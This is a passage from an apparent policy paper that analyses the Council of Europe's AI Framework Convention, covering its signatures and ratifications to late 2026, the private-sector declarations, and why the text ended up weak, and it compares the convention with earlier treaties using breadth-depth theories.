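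Their count looks too low. By the Explanatory Report's list of participants, the sample includes five observer states, four Council of Europe members and the EU, ten in all. The conclusion does not depend on the number, because it follows from the treaty's wording.

The paper's finding about the convention is also narrower than it may sound, because a duty that is not directed at general-purpose AI systems can still cover these systems. Article 16 does so when a ministry uses one. The paper is a working draft, and the finding is not based on how governments have applied the treaty at home. The sample also does not include the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models.

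The rest of the survey shows that national law would fill little of the gap. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues recorded are in binding law, and they found no binding duty outside the EU for model developers to have their models evaluated. Only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide duties in force for providers to assess systemic risks. The EU's duties come from its AI Act, and South Korea took no part in negotiating the convention.

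## September 2024 to December 2026: who signed, who ratified and what they declared

European negotiators accepted the looser private-sector clause so that more countries would join. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and Japan had reportedly threatened not to sign without that clause. All five signed within six months of the treaty opening for signature, but by late October 2026 none had ratified it. Only the EU, whose Commission had opposed the clause, had done so.

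### Twenty-one signatures

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories to the Council of Europe convention.

| Date of signature | Council of Europe members | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | EU, Israel, United States |
| November 2024 | Montenegro | |
| February and March 2025 | Liechtenstein, Switzerland | Canada, Japan |
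| May to September 2025 | Ukraine | Uruguay |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania | |

The EU signed for its 27 members, none of which has signed separately. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, all but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have signed. Signatures therefore cover 42 of the organisation's 46 members.

Only five of the eleven states outside the Council of Europe that took part in the negotiations have signed. Uruguay was the last of the five to sign, in September 2025, and the Council noted that it was the first Latin American signatory. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not signed. The four states that have signed since Uruguay are all European, and three of them (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and North Macedonia) are candidates for EU membership, so they would have to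 adopt the AI Act anyway if they joined.

Nine states and the EU signed on the opening day in Vilnius. Almost as many, eight states and the EU, signed a much more specialised Council of Europe treaty on recovering criminal assets when it opened in 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The concession may explain why the United States and the United Kingdom signed in Vilnius, but it did not produce an unusually large turnout.

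### Why the treaty is not in force

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, so four more are needed, including at least three from member states, 15 of which have signed.

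A three-month waiting period follows the fifth ratification, and the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the following month, according to *Canada and Japan sign Council of Europe’s first ever global treaty*, on the website of Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's Secretary General.

Under this rule, the convention was not in force at the end of 2026. The Dutch database's change log for the convention has no entry after 29 June, when the database added Albania's signature of two weeks earlier. The database has sometimes taken about a month to record a signature, so the October copy could have missed ratifications from late September onwards. Even if four states had ratified in late September, the convention would have entered into force on 1 January 2027 at the earliest.

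Some websites give a different account. In an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, Werner (2024) wrote that the treaty had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025, and named the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. The database contradicts all of this. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and France has not signed separately from the EU.

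The delay also limits the wide membership for which the negotiators accepted weaker obligations. States that did not take part in the negotiations cannot join until the treaty is in force. After Canada and Japan signed in Paris in February 2025, the Council of Europe held an event on African engagement in AI governance, but no African state had negotiated the treaty, so none can join yet. The Conference of the Parties does not exist yet. Each party has two years from joining to submit its first report, so no report can be due before 2029.

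### What a signature commits a state to

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified a treaty and is waiting for it to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long. At present, then, the EU's duty to other states under the AI convention is hardly greater than Albania's.

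This interim duty is clear for some treaties. A state that has signed an agreement to return a stolen painting must not burn the painting before ratifying. It is much harder to say what would defeat the purpose of the AI convention. A signatory's immigration ministry could buy an undocumented AI system to decide visa applications without breaking the interim duty, because the requirement to document such systems does not bind the state yet. A law abolishing every remedy against automated decisions would come closer to a breach, but its opponents would have a stronger case under the human rights treaties that the state had already ratified.

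A signature does not oblige a state to ratify, to report or to change any law, and a government can cancel its effect with a letter. The United States did this in 2002, when the Bush administration told the United Nations that it would not join the statute of the International Criminal Court. The database lists no renunciations of the AI convention, so no signatory appears to have done the same.

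### The declarations by Norway, Ukraine and the EU

Three of the 21 signatories have filed the declaration on private companies that the treaty requires of each party.

When Norway signed in Vilnius, it filed a one-sentence declaration undertaking to apply Chapters II to VI "to activities of private actors", with no exceptions. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had urged every member state to do this. The commitment probably added little to what Norway would have had to do anyway, because it applies most EU single-market law through the European Economic Area and expected to adopt the AI Act.

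Ukraine made the other choice when it signed in May 2025. It declared, in the clause's own words, that it would take "other appropriate measures" concerning private entities, in a manner consistent with the treaty's object and purpose. It did not name a law, a regulator or a programme, so other governments cannot tell from the declaration how people in Ukraine will be protected from harm by companies' AI systems. The treaty's wording arguably allows a declaration this short. If other governments accept it without objection, it will be a convenient model for any state that wants to disclose as little as possible. Ukraine also declared that the treaty would not apply to territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control there.

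In the declaration it filed when it ratified, the EU undertook to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and added that other EU law might contribute. The same text appears in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), so the EU had settled the wording by July 2025, ten months before it ratified.

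Norway and the EU both accept the treaty's chapters as the standard for private actors, but their declarations differ in two ways. Norway's covers all activities of private actors, which would include designing and training a model unless the research exemption applies. The EU's covers private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, and does not mention development. The EU's also names the AI Act as the law by which it will meet the chapters, so the EU can more easily answer questions about compliance by pointing to the Act. Norway's names no such law, so another party could ask whether Norwegian law meets the chapters.

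Two of the three governments that have declared a method chose the stricter one. The third, Ukraine, was not among those reported to have demanded the alternative. These declarations are weak evidence about the other 18 governments, because a government that is proud of its choice has more reason to declare early. The five governments that obtained the alternative have not yet said whether they will use it.

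### What the EU's ratification adds to EU law

The treaty adds almost nothing for companies in the EU for now. The European Parliament approved it in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the convention as a global baseline and the AI Act and related legislation as a higher standard. Commission officials had negotiated with that higher standard in mind, so new obligations for companies in the EU would have been surprising.

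Ratification may have some legal effect once the treaty is in force. International agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and rank above its ordinary legislation, so the Court of Justice interprets regulations consistently with them where it can. A court could therefore use the treaty to settle an ambiguity in the AI Act in favour of, for example, a fuller right to information. The EU would also have to report on how it applies the treaty to companies, and explain itself to the other parties if it repealed the Act. But it could file a new declaration at any time, choosing other measures.

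Outside the EU, only Norway has undertaken to apply the treaty's rules to its companies, and no state has taken on the detailed requirements of the European AI Act by signing. The declarations therefore do not support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's claim, made when the EU first signed and reported by Eunews, that the Act "goes global".

About ten weeks after ratifying, the EU postponed part of the law on which its declaration relies. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others. The high-risk category includes software for choosing between job applicants, so the duties will apply 16 months later than planned to the recruitment company that interviews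 applicants with an AI system.

The postponement did not breach the treaty, which is not in force and sets no dates. The EU did not have to amend its declaration either, because a promise to apply the treaty "through the implementation of" the Act can be read as covering whatever the Act requires at the time. The EU can therefore change its commitment on private companies by changing its own legislation, without taking any step under the treaty. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so the EU institutions knew of the plan when they ratified and left the declaration as it was.

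A gap could open if the treaty enters into force before December 2027. The EU would have promised to apply the chapters on remedies and risk management to the recruitment company while the Act's main requirements for the company's software were still suspended. The EU could answer that data protection and discrimination law protect applicants in the meantime. This defence is reasonable on remedies but weaker on risk management, because those laws were not written to make companies test AI systems.

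The delay applied to high-risk systems. The duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which Schwab and colleagues counted as binding and in force, stayed in place, so the delay is not evidence of a retreat on frontier developers.

### The governments that wanted the concession

**The United States.** The Biden administration signed with four and a half months left in office. An American president normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and there is no public sign that Biden or Donald Trump has asked for it. But in 2013 the Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention on mercury without a Senate vote, arguing that existing American law already allowed the country to comply. A later administration could try the same argument with the AI convention, since the treaty lets governments "maintain" measures they already have and lets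 each party decide how to deal with companies.

The Trump administration is very unlikely to try. At the Paris summit in February 2025, where Canada and Japan signed the convention, Vice President JD Vance refused to back the summit's declaration on "sustainable and inclusive" AI and, according to Worldcrunch, warned Europe against "excessive" regulation of technology. In January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the UN's framework convention on climate change, according to Telegraph.ng's *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty*. The American signature on the AI convention was still in the Dutch database nine months later. This is poor evidence of support, because the signature requires so little that an administration has little reason to revoke it.

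The United Kingdom signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, and its government welcomed the treaty as further protection for human rights and democracy (IET EngX, *UK signs first international legally binding treaty governing safe use*, 2024). The government can ratify a treaty once it has been laid before Parliament for 21 sitting days without either House objecting, which takes a few months at most.

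The government has moved faster on other Council of Europe projects. On the day the EU ratified the AI convention, the Committee of Ministers approved a special tribunal for Russia's aggression against Ukraine. By late November, Fakti.bg's *Ukraine calls for swift ratifications of tribunal against Russia* listed the United Kingdom, Iceland and Norway among nine states that had completed their domestic procedures to join it. All three had signed the AI convention in September 2024. A tribunal during a war is more urgent than an AI treaty, and the procedures may have been simpler. Still, these governments' procedures can clearly be quick, which suggests that they have left the AI convention waiting because it is a low priority.

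**Canada and Japan.** Both countries have signed without making a declaration, but neither has ratified. The Canadian government usually presents a treaty to the House of Commons for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, while Japan's parliament must approve the convention. Neither country would need a new law on private companies, since the private-sector clause accepts other appropriate measures. Canada's bill to regulate high-impact AI systems lapsed in January 2025, a month before Canada signed. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, but it mainly promotes research and use, and carries no penalties for companies. Both governments could probably cite existing law and voluntary guidelines, so the private-sector clause does not explain why they have not ratified.

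Israel is in the same position as these two, with a signature and nothing more.

### Signatures only, or a slow start?

On a pessimistic reading, the concession secured signatures and little else. The governments that obtained it have had about two years to ratify on terms they helped to write. The United States, whose membership mattered most to the European negotiators, now has an administration that opposes the kind of regulation the treaty encourages. The weaker clause will stay in the treaty unless every party accepts an amendment.

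Optimists can point out that Council of Europe treaties usually take years to gather parties. The table lists how long earlier ones took to enter into force.

| Treaty | Opened | In force | Ratifications needed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | January 1981 | October 1985 | 5 | 4 years 8 months |
| National minorities | February 1995 | February 1998 | 12 | 3 years |
| Human rights and biomedicine | April 1997 | December 1999 | 5 | 2 years 8 months |
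| Cybercrime | November 2001 | July 2004 | 5 | 2 years 7 months |
| Cultural heritage | October 2005 | June 2011 | 10 | 5 years 7 months |
| Violence against women | May 2011 | August 2014 | 10 | 3 years 3 months |

The AI convention was two years and three months old in December 2026, so it was not yet late by these standards. Individual governments can take far longer. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan all signed the cybercrime convention on the day it opened, but the United States ratified it in 2006, the United Kingdom in 2011, Japan in 2012 and Canada in 2015.

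The cybercrime convention is the closest comparison, because it has the same ratification threshold and attracted the same non-European governments. Two years after opening, it had four ratifications, from Albania, Croatia, Estonia and Hungary, while the AI convention had one. But this count exaggerates how far behind the AI convention is, because three of those four countries are now EU members, and the EU's single ratification of the AI convention takes the place of theirs. A treaty that 46 members could once ratify one by one now depends on the 19 outside the EU, many of which are small states with few officials to spare.

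Switzerland signed in March 2025, and on 28 October 2026 its government reviewed progress on putting the treaty into effect. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported that the government was preparing binding measures, supplemented by guidelines and voluntary commitments, and that a survey would establish where public authorities use AI and what the risks are. Switzerland has not abandoned the treaty, but it is not about to ratify while it is still finding out where its own offices use AI.

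The optimistic reading remains plausible for the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Their silence after two years is weak evidence against it, because each took a decade or more to ratify the cybercrime convention. The pessimistic reading is much stronger for the United States. The country took five years to ratify the cybercrime convention, but the Bush administration both signed that treaty and saw it through the Senate. The administration that negotiated the AI convention has left office, and its successor has shown no interest in it.

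The treaty's entry into force would not show which of the two readings is right, because Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland could bring it into force together with the EU, and none of them is reported to have asked for the concession. Hoxtell argues that the treaty's value will depend partly on ratifications outside Europe. Ratification by Canada or Japan would be a better test of what the concession achieved, particularly if the accompanying declaration named specific measures for private companies.

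## Why the text was weakened, and whether the causes would recur

Five explanations of the convention's loose wording have some support in the record, and they imply different things about the next negotiation.

| Explanation | What it predicts for another negotiation |
|---|---|
| American negotiators could not promise what Congress had not enacted | The United States accepts precise duties only where federal law already provides for them |
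| Governments protected their companies | Countries with large AI industries resist, and resist harder as the duties become more costly |
| The EU could concede cheaply because its AI Act already bound its market | The EU defends whatever touches its own law and gives way on the rest |
| A human rights body invites general principles | A technical or trade body would produce more precise rules |
| Negotiators chose breadth over depth | A smaller group would agree on stronger rules |

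### Testing the explanations

The limits on what the president can promise without Congress help explain the fight over companies, and they also fit the American wish to cover national security, since the president directs the security agencies and can make promises for them. Hoxtell links the lack of a federal framework to the American preference for high-level principles. But negotiators also loosened duties on public bodies, where the president needed much less from Congress. A firm duty to tell visitors to a government website that they are talking to a machine would hardly have required a new statute. This explanation therefore works well for the private-sector clause but poorly for the weaker verbs elsewhere.

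A promise that rests on a president's own powers may also be short-lived. Donald Trump rescinded the executive order that matched the American position on government contractors.

Industry's silence during the talks does not show whether governments were protecting their companies, because companies may have trusted governments to defend their interests. Hoxtell records that companies resisted heavy compliance costs and disclosure duties, so they would probably have objected more if the drafts had contained more of either.

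The American position only partly fits this explanation. If the United States had cared only about its companies, it would not have accepted full coverage of those that work for public authorities, which include some of its largest technology firms. It also would not have argued, as it reportedly did, against the security exemption, which shelters defence and intelligence contractors.

Some EU governments had similar concerns. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany also prioritized wide membership in the convention talks. Concern for their own AI companies may have made the looser text easier for them to accept, though no source on the convention says so.

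The EU's own law is the explanation with the most direct support. Hoxtell's government participant and both of his interviewees from the CAI's Bureau described the role of the AI Act, and he concludes that it guided the Europeans' entire negotiating posture. The EU's concessions fit this explanation, since it held firm on national security, where its members had just settled the limits of the AI Act, and gave way on companies. According to Squire Patton Boggs, the Commission also wanted the convention to ban some uses of AI, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. The adopted text contains no such ban, but the AI Act does, so people in the EU lost nothing by the omission.

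The EU still lost something by conceding, because European companies that compete in other countries' markets gain from a treaty that puts similar duties on their rivals. The preparatory committee had wanted a level playing field for this reason, and it may be part of why the Commission resisted for as long as it did. The reason the EU gave way also doesn't explain why anyone asked it to.

The Council of Europe's human rights mandate accounts for much of the treaty's generality, but it cannot explain why the text became weaker between January 2023 and March 2024, because the same body was responsible for the draft throughout. The Council has also produced a far more precise treaty, on cybercrime.

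A preference for wide membership explains more of the text than any other cause, because looser verbs make a treaty easier to join, whatever a government's particular worry. Thomas Schneider, the CAI's chair, defended the result in these terms, and Hoxtell quotes him as saying that effective AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible", with room for states to adapt their obligations to their own legal systems.

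The wish for broad membership doesn't explain the national security exemption, because the Europeans insisted on the exemption against the reported wishes of the United States. Officials can also cite broad membership when their aim is to avoid limits on what they do at home. The officials who resisted binding duties on research, for example, seem to have cared more about their own freedom than about attracting new members.

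Most of these explanations are compatible because they address different questions. The limits on the president and the protection of companies bear on why the United States made its demand, the AI Act and the wish for wide membership on why the Europeans accepted it, and the forum on the kind of text the negotiators started from. The sharpest conflict is between the two explanations of the American demand. If Congress was the obstacle, a federal law on AI companies would remove it, but if the aim was to protect companies, American negotiators would still resist a treaty that went further than that law.

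### Treaties that ask for little

Research on the choice between breadth and depth in treaties began partly as an argument about compliance. In the early 1990s several scholars observed that states mostly keep their treaty commitments even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this compliance may only reflect which treaties states choose to make.

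"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" uses the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears about as many mistakes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break, so high compliance with a treaty may only show that it requires little of them.

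Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. A 5 per cent cut holds if the punishment lasts two periods, but even permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general result is that deeper agreements need stronger punishments.

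By this measure the AI convention is very shallow for the EU, which can satisfy it with existing law. It is deeper for a state whose ministries keep no records of the AI systems they use. So a good compliance record in a few years would be weak evidence that the treaty had worked, unless the reports showed what governments had changed.

However, the lack of sanctions may not be the main reason why the convention is shallow. In the tariff model, a country cheats to gain at its partner's expense, and the partner can retaliate. A city that tells benefit applicants too little about an automated decision takes nothing from other countries, and no foreign government could sensibly retaliate by telling its own applicants less. Governments avoided stronger duties on public bodies mainly because those duties would have been inconvenient for them. The tariff model fits rules on companies better, because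 a country that alone imposes costly duties may lose business to countries that don't.

Downs and colleagues also suggest why small treaties might be stronger. If a group leaves out the states most likely to break the rules, the remaining members can set stricter rules and enforce them. They contrast this with the Mediterranean Plan, an environmental agreement that won consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping. Pollution then increased. But they answer "We do not know" to the question of whether states must choose between a strong rule and a wide community.

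### When more members need not mean weaker rules

*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) argues that agreements must choose between wide membership and deep commitments only when every member has to adopt the same policy.

In his model, each state *i* sets a level of some harmful activity, such as pollution. Call this level $x_i$ and the level the state would choose for itself $z_i$. Each state would like everyone else's pollution to be zero, so its welfare is

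$$U_i = -(x_i - z_i)^2 - \sum_{j \neq i} x_j^2$$

Without a treaty, every state pollutes at its preferred level. To make a treaty, one state proposes a list of members and a separate limit for each. The treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. If a member later cheats, the others go back to polluting freely for a set number of periods.

Gilligan works through an example with five states. Four prefer a level of 1, and the fifth, a reluctant state, prefers 2.

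| Pollution | No treaty | All five join | Reluctant state left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three other committed states | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Leaving out the reluctant state makes the treaty weaker. The three committed states that did not write the proposal value the reluctant state's modest cut, so they will accept much lower pollution limits in exchange. Letting them pollute more would not attract the reluctant state, which wants a high limit for itself and low limits for everyone else.

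If all members must have the same limit, they again have to choose between breadth and depth. The limit becomes an average of what the members want, weighted by how hard each is to satisfy, so a reluctant member raises it. Gilligan's example is the European Community's common external tariff, which required members to charge outsiders the same rate. Some members therefore had to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken, which set off a trade dispute with the United States.

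Gilligan's result depends on the generous assumption that a refusal would block the whole agreement. In his example, the reluctant state joins only for that reason, since it would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from the others' cuts while making none. Real treaties normally take effect without every state, and Gilligan does not claim that his model describes negotiations in general.

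In Gilligan's model, states can have different limits, but the treaty fixes each one, and each state makes its cut in return for cuts by others. The AI convention also lets parties treat their companies differently, but each government chooses its own approach and can change it whenever it likes, so it gets nothing in return for a stricter choice. The conditional opt-out that negotiators considered in early 2024 was closer to Gilligan's arrangement, because it lowered the requirement only for the states that needed this. His model therefore weakens the claim that admitting the United States required a looser default for everybody, though it doesn't show that Washington would have accepted the opt-out.

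Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, call the supposed dilemma too simple and probably misleading, because depth has several dimensions, of which specificity is only one. A government might object to a detailed rule but not to an inspector, or the reverse. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect breadth and depth to conflict when a large group first negotiates a trade agreement, because its members want such different things, but not in follow-up agreements. If that holds outside trade, one would expect the first AI treaty to be diluted the most, and a later protocol might do better.

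### Four treaties with more precise duties

| Treaty | An actual duty | Parties | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) | Make it a crime to access a computer system without right | About 80 states | Ratified in 2006 |
| Convention 108 on data protection (1981), updated as 108+ in 2018 | Let people see and correct the data that public bodies and companies hold on them | 55 states | Never joined |
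| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Cut consumption of certain chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to half the 1986 level by mid-1998 | Every UN member | Ratified in 1988 |
| WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (2003) | Put health warnings on at least 30 per cent of the main faces of a cigarette packet | 183, including the EU | Signed in 2004, never ratified |

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime is the strongest evidence that the AI treaty's weakness did not come from the character of the Council of Europe. The Council produced that convention too, with the United States, Canada and Japan taking part. It lists offences such as illegal access, data interference and computer-related fraud, and requires states to give their police specific powers, such as ordering a company to preserve data for up to 90 days. It also requires states to make companies liable for offences that their managers commit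 for the company's benefit.

Governments could accept this much detail because many of them, including the United States, had already made hacking a crime. They also needed one another's help, since a hacker in one country can attack a bank in another and leave the evidence in a third. And the treaty gives governments new powers over other people, whereas most of the AI convention limits governments themselves. Even so, states may enter reservations to certain articles.

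Convention 108, on data protection, has applied to companies as well as public bodies since 1981. It originally let a state exclude certain categories of data files by filing a declaration, but the 2018 update removed this limited opt-out. The update also requires organisations to notify a regulator of serious data breaches and gives independent regulators the power to impose penalties.

Covering companies was possible partly because Sweden, West Germany and France had already passed laws that did so. States also gained by joining, because members may not normally block the flow of personal data to one another on privacy grounds. States that stay out miss this benefit, whereas they would still share in the benefits of a cleaner atmosphere. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) counts eight non-European countries that signed up to the convention. The United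 States, which has no general federal privacy law for companies, is not one of them.

The update is less exact than EU law, however. It requires organisations to report serious breaches "without delay", while the EU's 2016 data protection regulation normally allows 72 hours. This is consistent with a larger and more varied group agreeing on less detail, though the EU also has a legislature and a court that make detailed rules easier to adopt. Countries have been slow to ratify the update. It needs 38 ratifications to take effect without every party to the original convention, and it was still short of that in 2025.

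The Montreal Protocol could set numerical limits because everyone could measure the chemicals it controlled. A handful of companies made nearly all CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, publicly backed international limits in 1986. According to Gilligan, the 29 states and the European Community that belonged to the treaty when it took effect in 1989 accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption. The treaty could take effect only after ratification by states that together represented two-thirds of consumption. The AI convention has no comparable condition, so it could take effect without any country that hosts a major AI developer.

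The protocol also let developing countries with low CFC use delay their cuts by ten years, which gave poorer states a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, which made refusal expensive.

Downs and colleagues class the Montreal Protocol as shallow because polluters had already made or planned most of the early reductions. This criticism applies more to the 1987 text than to the later changes. Members agreed in 1990 to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. If they failed to reach consensus, they could tighten the schedule by a two-thirds majority, without each government ratifying the change, whereas an amendment to the AI convention needs every party's acceptance.

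The tobacco treaty shows that a framework convention can include numerical rules. Its article on packaging says that warnings should cover at least half of the main faces and must cover at least 30 per cent. Packets are much the same everywhere, and anyone can check the size of a warning with a ruler. The article on tobacco taxes mostly makes recommendations, because governments guard their control of taxation. The same negotiators therefore wrote both precise and vague rules, depending on the subject.

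The tobacco treaty also requires a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising, but a state whose constitution forbids such a ban must instead restrict advertising as far as it can. A state therefore needs a constitutional obstacle to depart from the ban, whereas the AI convention lets any government choose "other appropriate measures" without giving a reason.

A protocol against illicit trade followed in 2012. It requires states to license manufacturers and ensure that every packet carries a unique marking, so that officials can trace smuggled cigarettes. About 70 parties have joined it, well under half the number in the main convention. This suggests that follow-up agreements still attract fewer members when they demand more, though states may also be slow to join because a tracing system costs money.

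### What the comparison says about the five explanations

American behaviour across the four treaties largely fits the explanation about Congress. The United States ratified the cybercrime treaty, where federal law already made hacking a crime, and the ozone treaty, where the environmental regulator already had power over ozone-depleting substances. It stayed out of the data protection treaty, and it has not ratified the tobacco treaty. Federal regulators had little authority over tobacco in 2003.

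But Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco products in 2009 and ordered warnings covering half of the front and back of cigarette packets. The United States still has not ratified, so domestic law seems to make American participation possible without making it likely.

The protection of companies fits less well. China and Japan both ratified the tobacco treaty, although the Chinese state owns the world's largest cigarette maker and the Japanese government is a major shareholder in Japan Tobacco. Having companies to protect may still have affected what they were willing to sign, and the treaty's weaker articles would be the place to look for evidence of this.

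All four treaties had a definable object. A cigarette packet, a tonne of CFCs and an unauthorised login are easier to specify than a risk to democracy, and even personal data has a workable legal definition. The AI convention covers every use of AI in every field, and one precise rule for both a visa office and a hospital would have been hard to write. This breadth, which the five explanations leave out, may have weakened the text as much as the number of countries did.

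### Would talks at the United Nations yield less?

Hoxtell infers that the causes would recur at the UN. Even a group of largely like-minded states struggled to agree on binding rules for AI, and the UN includes a far wider range of political systems. He also cites a civil society interviewee, who said that strong regional treaties can provoke weaker rival projects at the UN, as the Budapest Convention did, because states that dislike strict standards try to dilute them. He therefore expects little meaningful regulation in the near term from efforts such as the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement of 2024.

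The best reply starts with his own precedent. The UN's cybercrime convention, which Russia promoted and the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, kept most of the Budapest Convention's offences in similar wording and added others, including the spreading of intimate images without consent. Human rights groups object to its weak safeguards and to the broad police cooperation it requires. It protects people from governments less well than the Budapest Convention does, but it is no less precise, and it requires states to criminalise more conduct.

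UN bodies also sponsored the treaties on ozone and tobacco, which contain some of the clearest numbers in international law, so a wide forum can produce precise duties. In Gilligan's model, this is possible because a large group can agree on different limits for different members.

More countries may also bring more demands. Okolo and Raji describe a 2024 African Union strategy that lists environmental harm, including electronic waste and the threat data centres pose to water supplies, among its four main categories of AI risk. The Council of Europe's negotiators dropped their article on health and the environment. At the UN, African governments might have fought to keep it, though a longer list of subjects would also slow agreement.

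Hoxtell's inference is therefore persuasive for a treaty like this one, which restrains governments to protect human rights and democracy, because governments that reject those limits at home would be negotiating the text. His evidence is much weaker for a narrow treaty on a danger that most governments want to prevent.

### What one case can establish

Although it is only one case, the convention shows that states can agree on a binding AI treaty and that a government without a vote can obtain the clause it most wants. It also shows that shared values are not enough to produce precise duties on companies, since most of the governments in the talks professed the same values.

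There is good evidence that American demands shaped the final private-sector clause, because the order of events is known and interviews with both sides connect the clause to the American opt-in proposal. The evidence is much weaker on what caused the changes that no source attributes to anyone, such as the loss of the article on health.

We cannot tell from this case how much each cause mattered, because all of them were present at once. The United States had no federal AI law, the EU was finishing one, a human rights body hosted the talks, and wide membership was the goal. Examining more clauses would not help much, since the same governments negotiated all of them in the same two years.

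The four other treaties add variation, but they are not a fair sample. They are well known because states managed to conclude them, whereas negotiations that collapsed left no treaty to compare. Downs and colleagues found the same selection problem in the research on compliance, and here it probably makes precise agreement look easier than it is. The treaties' subjects also differ from AI in many ways at once.

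A second AI negotiation would be a better test if one of the conditions had changed, and the most informative change would be an American federal law on AI companies. If American negotiators then offered other countries the same duties, the lack of legislation would look like the main obstacle in 2024. If they still refused, as the country has done on tobacco since 2009, there would have to be another reason.

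## How specific a negotiated floor for frontier AI developers could be

In early December 2026 the United States still had no federal law on frontier AI developers. A pessimist could argue from this that an international floor would turn out as vague as the convention:

1. A treaty is no more precise than its least willing indispensable party can implement.
2. For a floor on frontier developers, the United States is indispensable.
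3. The United States has no general federal duty on those developers.

On this view, a negotiated floor could be no more specific than the convention's Article 16, which requires each state to take measures to manage risk but lets it decide what they are.

The conclusion also assumes that a government can promise only what its law already requires. This fairly describes the Biden administration in 2023, but it isn't generally true. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes chemical companies declare certain substances and admit international inspectors. The United States ratified it in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law that put those duties on American companies until October 1998.

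### Precise duties can be cheap

The least willing party limits how much a treaty demands more than how precise it is. A reluctant government mostly objects to the burden of a rule, and an exact rule can demand very little. "Report a stolen model within 15 days" is far more exact than "prevent harm by appropriate means". A government that wanted to protect its companies might well prefer the exact rule, because the companies would know when they had done enough.

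Governments most prefer vague rules when the rules apply to them, as most of the convention's do. A floor would constrain companies instead, which removes one reason for vagueness but gives companies a reason to lobby. Negotiators can also make an exception for one party without loosening the rule for the others, as the tobacco treaty does for countries whose constitutions protect advertising.

### What other countries could do without the United States

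The United States and China build most of the leading models. Schwab and colleagues found that, based on estimated computing power, neither Mistral AI nor Cohere, the leading French and Canadian developers, had trained a model at the scale at which California's frontier law starts to apply. A floor without the United States would therefore bind governments that have almost no frontier developers in their countries.

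They could still regulate foreign companies as a condition of selling to their residents, as the EU does. Scholars disagree about whether this changes what the companies do elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare full documentation only for Europe, because paperwork costs little compared with training. Another argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so a company that follows them for Europe has followed them for everyone. The disagreement narrows when testing and disclosure are considered separately. A developer that tests a model's hacking skills for European regulators has also tested the model it sells in Brazil, but it can easily withhold the test report from Brazilians.

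Rules on sales have little effect on a model that the company does not sell. If a developer kept its best model for its own research, a regulator in Brussels would have little power over it, and only the government of the country where the laboratory is could send inspectors. The United States is therefore essential for rules on theft and internal use, but much less important for rules on testing before release.

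By the same reasoning, China is also indispensable. It did not take part in the Strasbourg talks, so they offer no evidence about how precise a text it would accept. The pessimistic argument is stronger than it looks on China, though weaker on American law.

### The duties that American states impose

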